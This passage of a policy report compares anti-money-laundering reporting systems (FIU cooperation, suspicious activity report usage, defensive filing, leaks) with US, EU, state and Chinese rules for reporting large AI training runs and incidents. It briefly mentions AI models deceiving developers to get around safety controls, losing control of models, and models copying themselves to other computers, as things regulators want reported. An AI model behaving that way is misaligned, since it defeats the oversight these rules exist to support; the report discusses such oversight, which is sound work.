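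Under the offer, banks in different countries would still communicate only through their FIUs. If a bank in country A's taskforce found a new account linked to the furniture fraud, with payments going to country B, it would tell its own FIU. That FIU would write to country B's FIU over the Egmont Secure Web, and country B's FIU could then ask the banks in its partnership to look for related accounts.

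Country A would need country B's prior consent for each new disclosure. Country B has let country A show Daniel Weber's name only to the fraud police and a prosecutor, so country A would have to ask again before showing it to six private banks. Country B might well hesitate, since those banks could have branches in dozens of other countries.

This route is slower than direct contact. According to FATF, sending a partnership's queries through the traditional FIU channels can add formality and time, and replies come faster where partnerships have agreed on contact points and deadlines in advance. The Egmont statement promises more structured cooperation but sets no deadline or budget for it. The main advantage of the FIU route is that the channel, consent rules and membership already exist, so national partnerships would not have to negotiate them from scratch.

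### Privacy, smaller banks and closed accounts

Critics object that partnerships expose people to scrutiny without a court finding grounds for it. This argument helped narrow joint monitoring in the Netherlands before it became law, and the dispute continues under the new EU rules. The campaign group Privacy First wants the Dutch government to add safeguards against unchecked surveillance and profiling when it implements the rules, according to Statewatch's *More profiling and surveillance under new EU anti-money laundering rules*. The Dutch data-protection authority accepts that the rules could make the fight against money laundering more effective. But it considers the extra sharing justified only if the measures demonstrably work and protect privacy well enough, as Security Management's *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet* reports. By that standard, the weak published results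 also make the sharing harder to justify legally.

Some schemes protect privacy by sharing very little. In May 2026, France opened a national register that banks use to warn each other about accounts they suspect of receiving stolen money. It contains account numbers but no names, and deletes each entry after 13 months. Mexican banks use a form of private matching, in which they exchange scrambled entries through a central computer that passes them on without accessing or keeping the data. A bank can find out that another has flagged a customer without either bank sharing its files. These designs suit simple warnings better than complicated cases, in which investigators need to know why a bank was suspicious.

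Partnerships can also favour large banks. Authorities often choose members for their market share and their ability to contribute, and cannot work closely with hundreds of firms at once. COSMIC started with six banks, and Data Fusion has eight. The members learn things about customers and criminal methods that their smaller competitors do not, and Singapore's authorities have worried that risky customers will move to banks outside COSMIC. An equivalent group for AI firms would face the same imbalance.

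The UK tries to spread the benefit through its alerts and ten working groups run by its FIU, whose members include accountants, insurers, estate agents and art auctioneers. Article 75 is in principle open to reporting entities of every size, but the cost of secure systems and legal assessments may make it hard for small firms to join. Alerts only partly replace membership, since they may describe how a fraud works without revealing which of a firm's customers the police are asking about.

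The harm to customers can be more immediate. When the police ask a bank about someone, the bank may close the account rather than risk a penalty, even if the person is innocent. FATF reports that members of partnerships like JMLIT have done this after receiving intelligence. If banks share their suspicions, several may close a person's accounts around the same time. In the cuckoo smurfing example, the family in Sydney could lose its account for receiving money it was owed. Closing accounts can also hurt investigations by alerting real criminals and pushing them towards firms that watch less closely.

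Singapore gives banks guidance on managing such risks without closing accounts unnecessarily and has a working group on the problem. British authorities discuss with the industry how to review accounts in a balanced way. South Africa encourages banks to consult investigators before acting on anything they learn in its partnership, so that a bank does not close an account the police want to watch. Under Article 75, a bank must at least reach its own conclusion about the customer instead of copying another bank's. That conclusion can still be wrong, and the ban on tipping off may prevent the bank from telling the customer why it closed the account.

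## How much of what is reported gets used?

Many reports go unread because firms file far more than investigators can open. For 2024, Egmont Group members counted 22.6 million suspicious activity reports, 305 million reports of large cash transactions, and 852 million threshold reports on transactions such as wire transfers and property sales. If the last two categories do not overlap, firms filed about fifty reports because of a transaction's size for every one they filed because of suspicion.

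These totals are rough because the number of units that answer the group's annual survey varies. A total can rise because more units replied, or because a large country introduced a new threshold report, even if crime did not change.

Members sent about one request abroad for every thousand suspicious activity reports. Reports can still be useful without leading to such a request, because many concern crimes with no foreign link and a report can help the police at home without being shared abroad. FinCEN sent 539 requests abroad in fiscal 2025, or one for every 8,900 suspicious activity reports, and received 1,131.

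A small number of exchanges can also recover a lot of money. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign units to help intercept the proceeds of online fraud. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals, covering $362.6 million in reported losses. Its partners froze half of that sum, and $95.5 million has gone back to the victims.

### Reports that investigators open

The most detailed evidence on use concerns American cash reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the 167 million reports that firms filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), law-enforcement agencies opened or downloaded 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Fewer than 1% were opened more than twice.

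The 5.4% figure doesn't count use of the copies that some large agencies keep on their own computers. GAO included most of those systems in its count for 2023 and found that agencies had opened about 4 million of the ten-year period's reports that year, still less than 3% of them.

Neither figure measures use exactly. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. The IRS system records a report as opened whenever someone loads a page that includes information from it. But the FinCEN portal shows some details in its search results, so an investigator can learn what they need without opening a report.

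GAO also surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60% replied. It estimated that 96% of agencies had used cash reports in the previous three years and that 91% considered them important. This is compatible with the low share of reports opened, because investigators search the collection for a suspect's name and ignore the other reports.

IRS tax investigators use the reports in the same way. They searched the reports in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think-tank, cites the 11.7% as evidence that the system works poorly. It also says that cash reports started 9.2% of investigations, but FinCEN's figure is 9.2% of the 11.7%, or about 1% of all investigations. The IRS also points to a 98% conviction rate in cases that used reports, but it gives no rate for cases without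 them, so the figure does not show how much the reports helped.

FinCEN publishes the share of active FBI investigations linked to a suspicious activity report or a cash report. RegReport (2024) gives the figures for fiscal 2023.

| FBI programme | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organised crime and drugs | 36.9% | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 33.8% | 38.8% |
| Transnational organised crime | 22.1% | 32.8% |
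| Public corruption | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| International terrorism | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The transnational programme has since added foreign terrorist organisations to its name, so its two figures may cover different kinds of case. A link also seems to require only that a suspect appears in a report, even if agents learned nothing new from it. Suspects in these five programmes appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, roughly one in 240 of those that firms filed that year.

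Investigators value the reports highly. In FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said the data helped them find new leads. But FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful, and GAO had already judged FinCEN's surveys unreliable. Investigators who find the database useless may also be less likely to respond.

Better evidence would require agencies to record how they use the reports, and GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that they largely do not. In the later survey, only 13% tracked their use of cash reports. Some agencies avoid mentioning the reports in court papers, partly to keep their methods secret, which makes it harder to work out later how much the reports contributed. Banks told GAO (2024) that they wanted more advice on how to improve their reports, but without these records FinCEN cannot easily tell them which reports were useful.

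### Follow-up in Europe

The best-known European estimate comes from Europol's report *From Suspicion to Action* (2017), which found that authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious activity reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. The figure is old, and it combines countries with different reporting rules. Dutch firms, for example, must report transactions that are merely "unusual", so investigators probably follow up a smaller share of their reports.

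The Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) compares official evaluations of 23 European and neighbouring jurisdictions, including the UK, Switzerland, Türkiye and Israel. The evaluators rated how well each jurisdiction used financial intelligence and, separately, how well it cooperated with other countries.

| Rating | Use of financial intelligence | International cooperation |
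|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 |
| Substantial | 5 | 14 |
| Moderate | 15 | 8 |
| Low | 2 | 0 |

A moderate rating means that a country needs major improvements. Most of the 23 were rated higher for helping foreign authorities than for using intelligence themselves. The evaluators often blamed poor reports from firms, a shortage of analysts, and police who did not always act on what the FIU sent them. Authorities in an international network for compute reports might likewise exchange information efficiently and then do little with it.

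Countries with good laws did not always use intelligence well. Gibraltar complied fully with the FATF standard on FIUs but received a low rating for its use of intelligence. The evaluations date from 2015 to 2024, and some countries have changed a lot since theirs. The UK's moderate rating is from 2018, before the levy that paid for more staff.

### Defensive filing

A firm files defensively when it reports a customer mainly to protect itself. It may face a large fine if it misses a criminal, but the law protects it if it reports an innocent customer in good faith. A bank that cared only about its own costs would therefore file a report whenever

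*chance that the customer is a criminal × average cost of missing a criminal > cost of filing*

Suppose a report costs a bank $100 in staff time. Regulators never notice most of the criminals the bank fails to report, but a few cases lead to fines of many millions, so each missed criminal costs the bank $100,000 on average. The bank should then report anyone with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being a criminal, including many customers who are almost certainly innocent. This makes sense for the bank because it doesn't pay for the time spent reading its reports. If every bank does the same, the FIU will struggle to find the serious cases.

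In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services, FinCEN's largest ever against a securities broker, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The penalty was for wilful violations, but it may still lead cautious compliance officers to report more.

Nobody knows how many reports are defensive, since firms do not state their motives. The Egmont comparison found that in the jurisdictions with the lowest ratings, defensive reports overwhelmed the authorities with cases that gave no real grounds for suspicion. In the United States, a likely example is reports of structuring, which firms file about customers who seem to be avoiding the $10,000 cash threshold. Firms filed over 575,000 of these in fiscal 2023, about one in eight of all suspicious activity reports. Some of those customers were surely criminals, but a shop that takes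 in $9,000 on a normal day will produce the same pattern.

Cloud companies would have a similar incentive to report every large customer if a government fined them heavily for each illicit training run they missed, although they would have far fewer customers to report. Fining them only for neglecting to look for such runs would weaken that incentive.

### Germany's backlog

In June 2017 Germany moved its FIU from the federal criminal police to the customs administration. The reform also required more kinds of business to report and changed when they had to do so. Within months the unit had a backlog of tens of thousands of reports.

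The move had also cut the analysts off from information they needed. The unit gained access only gradually to the police information network, the register of criminal proceedings and, from 2020, some tax data. An analyst who cannot check whether a customer has a criminal record will take longer to decide whether a report matters, and may decide wrongly.

Germany's financial intelligence unit became the subject of a public scandal after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 with €1.9 billion missing from its accounts. German media reported that the unit had held back incriminating reports about the company. In September 2021 prosecutors investigating the unit searched the finance and justice ministries. By late 2022 the unit had more than 100,000 unprocessed reports, and its head left the post.

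This kind of neglect does more harm than leaving millions of American cash reports unopened. A suspicious activity report may describe money that is about to leave the country, so it can lose much of its value within days. The German police also depended on the unit to pass reports on, whereas in the United States hundreds of agencies can search the database themselves, so an investigator can find a report that nobody at FinCEN has read.

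### The FinCEN Files

Wide access also creates a risk of leaks. In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports covering over $2 trillion in transactions between 1999 and 2017. A US court sentenced the source of the leak, a senior adviser at FinCEN, to six months in prison in 2021.

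The leak revealed bank employees' suspicions, untested in court, about people who had no chance to answer them. It also showed that large banks had kept moving money for customers they had repeatedly reported. The journalists had a strong public-interest argument for publishing, because the secrecy of the reports had also hidden how little some of them achieved.

The adviser already had lawful access to the reports, so better protection against hackers would not have prevented the leak. Many more people have access today. FinCEN trained 15,300 users in fiscal 2025. An investigator may download 5,000 reports in one session, more than twice as many as the journalists received.

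The US Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found several failings, including in how FinCEN grants other agencies bulk access and draws up agreements with them, according to Orrick's *Treasury’s OIG reports on FinCEN BSA data management compliance* (2026). A government that wants many investigators to use its reports has to trust all of them, or at least be able to check afterwards who opened which reports.

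### The value of an unopened report

Supporters of broad reporting argue that a report can become useful years later, when the same name comes up again. In the furniture case, the director's old cash deposit meant nothing until two banks became suspicious of the director's companies. GAO's figures partly support this argument. Agencies opened 5.7% of cash reports within three years of filing, and had opened 7.6% of those from 2014 after nine years, leaving more than 92% unopened.

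Search tools strengthen the argument, because an investigator can check millions of reports in seconds. Investigators also often need many reports to understand one network. Agencies reviewed 16,172 reports in the 37 successful prosecutions they nominated for FinCEN's annual awards in fiscal 2025, or about 437 per case. These were presumably among their best cases.

Reports can also influence criminals who never appear in them. Many officials told GAO that criminals take extra steps to avoid cash reports, such as splitting up deposits, and that this makes them easier to catch by other means. Even a search with no results can be informative, because if a bank handles a lot of cash but has filed no cash reports, its controls may be failing.

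However, the database also costs banks money and reduces their customers' privacy, so it matters how much investigators would lose with fewer reports. GAO estimated that 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports in place of cash reports, and that 64% could have done so about as efficiently. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had risen with inflation. A threshold at that level would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

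The IRS would lose more than most agencies from such a change. In nearly half of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a cash report for less than $20,000. But officials from the IRS and two other federal agencies told GAO that banks should be able to exempt more low-risk cash businesses, such as established restaurants. That would remove many reports about ordinary trade while keeping those about small deposits by people the banks know less well.

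### Recent reforms in the United States and the UK

The US government has begun to discourage defensive filing. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they don't have to report customers just because their transactions are close to $10,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. Banks also don't have to review a customer again after every report or, according to PYMNTS, document every decision not to file one.

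A larger reform would change what regulators punish. FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule in April that would let firms concentrate on their riskiest customers and activities. Once a bank had set up a proper compliance programme, regulators would generally take major action only over "significant or systemic failures". FinCEN accepts in the proposal that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. In the formula above, the rule would lower the average cost of missing a criminal, so a bank would have less reason to report customers who are almost certainly innocent.

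The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, but in late October 2026 these rules were still proposals. They would also leave the requirements for individual reports unchanged, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. In September the Treasury said it might raise reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether the overhaul will make supervision smarter or weaker.

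Some of the other changes leave investigators with less information. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their ultimate owners to it, which will make it harder to connect two companies that one person controls. It has also delayed a rule requiring investment advisers to report suspicions, which will now take effect in January 2028. In November it dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying details on much smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

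FinCEN has instead asked for more reports along parts of the border with Mexico. Money-transfer firms and similar businesses there must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 until March 2027. FinCEN renewed this order in September 2026 but limited it to certain ZIP codes in Texas and New Mexico. A temporary local threshold like this can target a known problem without adding reports from the rest of the country.

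That month US regulators also clarified that a bank may discuss the transactions behind a suspicious activity report with a customer, but must keep the report's existence secret. It may even tell the customer that it has restricted an account because of possible fraud. This could help innocent customers clear up a misunderstanding.

The main recent change in the UK raised the threshold for consent requests, but did not reduce the number of suspicions firms must report. A bank that suspects a £2,000 payment must still report it, but no longer has to wait for an answer before processing it.

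### AI in filing and sorting

Banks have long used software to flag unusual payments, and US policy now encourages them to use AI more widely. FinCEN's April proposal would give them credit for advanced monitoring, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Such monitoring includes federated learning, in which several banks train a shared model without giving each other their customers' data. Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reports that two senior Republican congressmen urged FinCEN in June 2026 to let banks use AI throughout their compliance work.

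AI could reduce false alarms if it recognises innocent patterns better than older software. But it could encourage defensive filing by making reports cheaper to write. If the bank in the earlier example could file a report for $10 instead of $100, it would have reason to report anyone with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being a criminal. US filings have not surged so far. Suspicious activity reports rose from 4.6 million in fiscal 2023 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, slower growth than in the year before.

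The agencies that receive the reports may benefit most from the written explanations, which are hard to search by keyword. One bank may write that a customer "acts for others" and another that someone "seems to be a front". A search by meaning, like the one FinCEN has planned, could find both. It could point investigators to many old reports, but someone would still have to check whether the suspicion was justified.

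## Who already has to report large-scale computing, and to whom?

An authority collecting compute reports would receive far fewer filings than FinCEN, at least at first. As of December 2026, no US federal rule appears to require cloud companies to tell the government who is training large AI models on their chips. The closest duties in force apply to AI developers. The European Union requires them to notify the European Commission about models trained with a great deal of compute, and California requires them to report dangerous incidents.

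These duties differ in who reports on whom. Suppose a developer in Brazil rents chips from a US cloud company to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A customer report would come from the cloud company and identify the developer and the size of the job. A developer report would come from the Brazilian company and might describe how it tests the model and protects it from theft. An incident report would describe something that went wrong, such as theft of the model.

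Only the customer report works like a bank's report, because it doesn't depend on the honesty of the company it describes. Incident reports usually arrive too late to stop a training run that breaks a limit, though governments can learn from them which risks to look for.

### A proposal modelled on banking

In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks at compute providers. The checks would start at roughly the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. They wanted it reviewed regularly by the government and industry, who might lower it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, or raise it if society became better at managing the risks.

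The provider would normally check the customer before the training run began. A job of this size needs thousands of chips and costs tens of millions of dollars, so the customer usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales team. If a customer's use grew gradually, the provider could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the check. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. That is plausible for honest customers, but a developer splitting up a training run would aim for just below the threshold.

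Providers would keep records of everyone they had granted or refused compute above the threshold. They would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs might include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, having funding from an unclear source, or requesting much more compute than a leading model normally needs.

A provider would therefore check customers who cross the threshold and report only those who fit the profile. This makes the proposed report closer to a suspicious activity report than to a threshold report. The authority would receive few enough reports to read them all, but it might not learn that a well-known developer with ordinary funding was quietly exceeding an agreed limit unless it asked for the provider's records.

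Egan and Heim propose that a new unit in the US Department of Commerce run the scheme, since the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already administers export controls. One of their aims was to close a gap in those controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced US chips but not from renting them through the cloud. Rented chips are also easier to control, because a provider can switch off a customer's access at any time, while a government cannot recall an exported chip.

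The new unit could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim also suggested spot checks, and rewards for employees who reported violations. They recognised that the companies would know much more about the technology than the officials supervising them, so they advised the government to bring in outside experts to avoid depending on the industry's view.

### Biden's executive order

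The US government took up much of this idea almost immediately. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI (Federal Register, 2023), which required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers and the owners of large computing clusters, and to propose a rule for cloud companies.

| Who would report | About what | Initial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Planned and current training, protection of the finished model, results of safety tests | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data |
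| Owners of computing clusters | The cluster's location and total computing power | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre |
| Cloud companies | Foreign customers' training runs | 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster of the size above |

A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take just under 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. In practice it would take several weeks, because no training run uses chips at their full speed.

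The threshold for cloud companies had a gap. A training run counted only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a sufficiently large cluster in a single data centre. A run of any size would not have counted if a foreign customer had spread it across several smaller data centres.

For developers and cluster owners, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, so Commerce could act without first writing a rule. In January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to selected companies, and by September it had received initial responses from major developers and compute providers, according to the law firm WSGR. The US government did therefore briefly receive reports of this kind. For cloud companies, the order relied on a law on economic emergencies, and Commerce had to propose a rule and invite comments.

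### The January 2024 draft on foreign customers

Commerce published that proposal on 29 January 2024. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo 2024) traces it to January 2021, when President Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks in the SolarWinds attack. The plan stalled early in Biden's term when the industry objected. The 2024 draft revived it and added reports on AI training.

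The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require US cloud companies to verify a foreign customer's identity before opening an account, and to identify anyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it. Companies would also have to report any deal with a foreign customer that they know could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The proposal takes its definition of knowledge from US export rules, which count awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

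The deadline was 15 days from the transaction, or from the moment the company learned of it. If the Brazilian developer signed its contract on 1 March, the cloud company would have to report by 16 March. The report would contain:

- the customer's name, address, ultimate owners, contact details and means of payment
- the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, with dates and times
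- the estimated number of operations, and the expected start and end of the training run
- information on training practices, including the type of chip
- the customer's measures for protecting the finished model, and any serious security breaches in the past four years

Commerce could ask follow-up questions, and the company would have another 15 days to answer. An FIU has a similar power to ask a bank for more records.

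The draft also covered resellers, which rent computing power from a large cloud company and rent it out again. Without this rule, the Brazilian developer could go through a reseller in Chile, and the US company would see only the reseller's name. Under the draft, the reseller would have 15 days to report the training run to the US company, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The US company would have to stop supplying a reseller that kept ignoring the rule.

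Some provisions dealt with arrangements with no close parallel in banking. An American investor might pay for part of its stake in a foreign AI company with credits for its own cloud service. It would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe the company would use the credits to train a model of concern. A deal could also become reportable partway through if the model turned out to be more capable than expected.

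Besides collecting reports, Commerce could bar a foreign customer who had used US cloud services for cyberattacks, or restrict customers from a whole country where many people did so. Cloud companies would have at least 180 days to comply, and most training runs would be over by then.

### Objections to the draft

Under the draft rule, a cloud company could not easily tell which training runs to report. The rule described the models in terms of dangerous capabilities and "at least tens of billions of parameters", but it did not repeat the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order and left Commerce to publish the technical conditions later. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist, 2024) urged Commerce to clarify whether the order's thresholds would apply, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. WSGR warned that a broad definition could require reports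 on nearly every foreign party that trained an AI model.

A company that broke the rule could have faced a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The fine for failing to report a customer who rented $50 million of compute could therefore have reached $100 million. Wilful violations could have led to 20 years in prison. With a vague definition and penalties this large, a cautious company would have reported almost every foreign customer that was training a model, much as banks file defensive reports.

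A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents, but it would probably also have to ask the customer for details it does not normally hold, such as training methods and past security breaches. Customers might be reluctant to answer. Welch and Fist give the example of a French AI company whose US cloud provider develops competing models. They also point out that anyone rich enough to pay for a leading training run can afford false documents and shell companies.

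Foreign governments had their own reasons for concern, because the draft would have given Washington a list of the largest AI projects that foreigners ran on American chips and the power to stop some of them. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French experts warned President Macron that the US plans threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance" in AI. Allison and Triolo preferred that developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information with each other.

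The draft applied only to foreign customers. If an American company whose main owners were all American had rented the same chips for the same purpose as the Brazilian developer, the cloud company would have had nothing to report. This made sense for a rule against foreign hackers, but it would seriously weaken a system for enforcing a limit on training, since American companies develop many of the most advanced models.

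The draft also did not copy the ban on tipping off. It would have required cloud companies' identification programmes to set out how they would notify customers when they disclosed identifying information. Commerce apparently expected most of these customers to be legitimate businesses with no reason to flee.

### The September 2024 draft on developers and clusters

In September 2024 Commerce published a second draft, which would have made its survey of developers and cluster owners a regular reporting requirement. According to WSGR, it would have applied to US companies and individuals that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, acquired a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. Commerce could then have learned of a training run before it began.

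A company would first notify BIS by email. BIS would reply with a questionnaire, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would probably cover its hardware, its security, who possessed its models, and the results of testing those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or copying themselves to other computers. The company would then report every quarter. If it stopped all the relevant activities, it would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

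Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies met the criteria. Fifteen companies would file 60 quarterly reports a year, so even a small office could read every one closely. FinCEN cannot do this with the reports it receives.

The September draft would have required the American rival, which the January draft left out, to report for itself. It would not have covered the Brazilian developer, which is not a US company. The US cloud company would have had to report its cluster if it was large enough, but that report need not have revealed what each customer did with the cluster. Even under both rules, no other company would have had to report an American developer's training run.

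The Defense Production Act generally requires the government to keep a company's information confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. This would have reassured developers, but Commerce could not have exchanged their reports with foreign authorities as routinely as FIUs exchange intelligence.

### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Commerce had not finalised either draft by then and does not appear to have done so since. A database of AI laws still listed the cloud rule as a proposal in March 2025. Commerce might still revive the cloud rule's identity checks, because they also rest on an order Trump issued in 2021. But the instruction to collect reports on AI training came from Biden's order.

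Federal policy has since relied largely on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. The order asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Coverage depends on a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not directly on the amount of compute. Developers may decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps.

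The administration has also put direct pressure on developers. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House group called the SI Force gave developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. These measures concern known companies and their models, so they would not help officials discover a developer they had never heard of, whereas a report from a cloud company might.

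### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest compute-based reporting duty now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

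If the Brazilian developer planned to offer its model in the EU, it would know from the start that 2 × 10²⁶ operations would far exceed the threshold, so it would have to notify the Commission well before it finished training. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute used, but the Commission decides. The Commission also publishes a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk.

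The developer files the notification. The cloud company that supplies the chips has no matching duty under the AI Act to tell the Commission about its customer, so the Commission has no second set of records to check developers' filings against. The developer's duty applies to companies that put models on the European market, so a developer that trained a model abroad and kept it for its own use could largely escape it.

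Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with each regulator outside the EU with which it has a confidentiality arrangement. This may give the Commission a legal way to share developers' notifications abroad.

### Incident reports in California and New York

US states have moved ahead of Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced AI models, covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The think tank considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

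California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths or injuries that result from someone stealing a model or a developer losing control of one. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can also count, even if nobody has been hurt.

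The California law uses compute to determine which developers it covers, but it does not require them to send the state a running total of their computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. California may share incident reports with its legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients.

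California is still working out how to apply its AI law, and its choices could affect AI governance in other countries, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks, will oversee the law.

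### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for federal regulation. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, where Egan and Heim wanted to put theirs, and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare the proposals and don't mention a requirement in any of them for cloud companies to report their customers.

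The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill by two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to dealing with compute. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on the "inputs" they use to develop new models. Compute is one of the main inputs, so the Center would need to know how much each company used. It could ask the companies, and the bill would also place government evaluators inside them.

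The bill's sponsors also want companies to report incidents and pay civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office. States could adopt stronger protections. The government could stop a dangerous model in an emergency almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

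Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would carry out the checks. A developer that trained a model in secret would presumably not apply for approval, so the government would need another way to find it.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The original version, introduced in July, would have required independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covered developers based on their research and development spending, according to the office of Rep. Obernolte, its sponsor at the time. A regulator could check spending in a company's accounts without counting computing operations. But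 a developer could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its work among several companies, as it could with a compute threshold.

### China's filing rules

China's main reporting duties for AI apply to services offered to the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, however much compute it uses.

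Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within hours. Such incidents could include a break-in at an AI company. But neither set of rules contains a compute threshold or requires cloud companies to report their customers' training runs.

Chinese companies also need official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies. A foreign government that wanted information about a Chinese training run would therefore probably have to request it from the Chinese government.

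The table compares the main rules and drafts, and shows whether the authority that receives the reports could share them abroad.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, January 2024 (not in force) | Cloud companies | Foreign customers' large training runs | Commerce Department | The draft does not say |
| US draft, September 2024 (not in force) | US developers and cluster owners | Large training runs and clusters, security, test results | Commerce Department | Restricted by the Defense Production Act |
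| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers | Models above 10²⁵ operations; serious incidents | European Commission | Allowed if the foreign regulator has a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers | Critical safety incidents; the largest also report on internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | The law lists only US recipients |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | Safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | Unclear |
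| Chinese rules (in force) | Providers of public AI services; network operators | Algorithms and security assessments; cybersecurity incidents | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration | Unclear |

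## What would a compute report have to contain?

A compute report would have to show who controls the customer, how many operations the rented chips carried out and when, and whether the job was probably training. The last point is the hardest to establish, and some ways of checking it could conflict with the US Constitution.

### From a bill to a number of operations

The provider has to estimate how fast the chips really worked. It can start from the peak speed that manufacturers publish:

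*operations = number of chips × peak operations per chip per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds*

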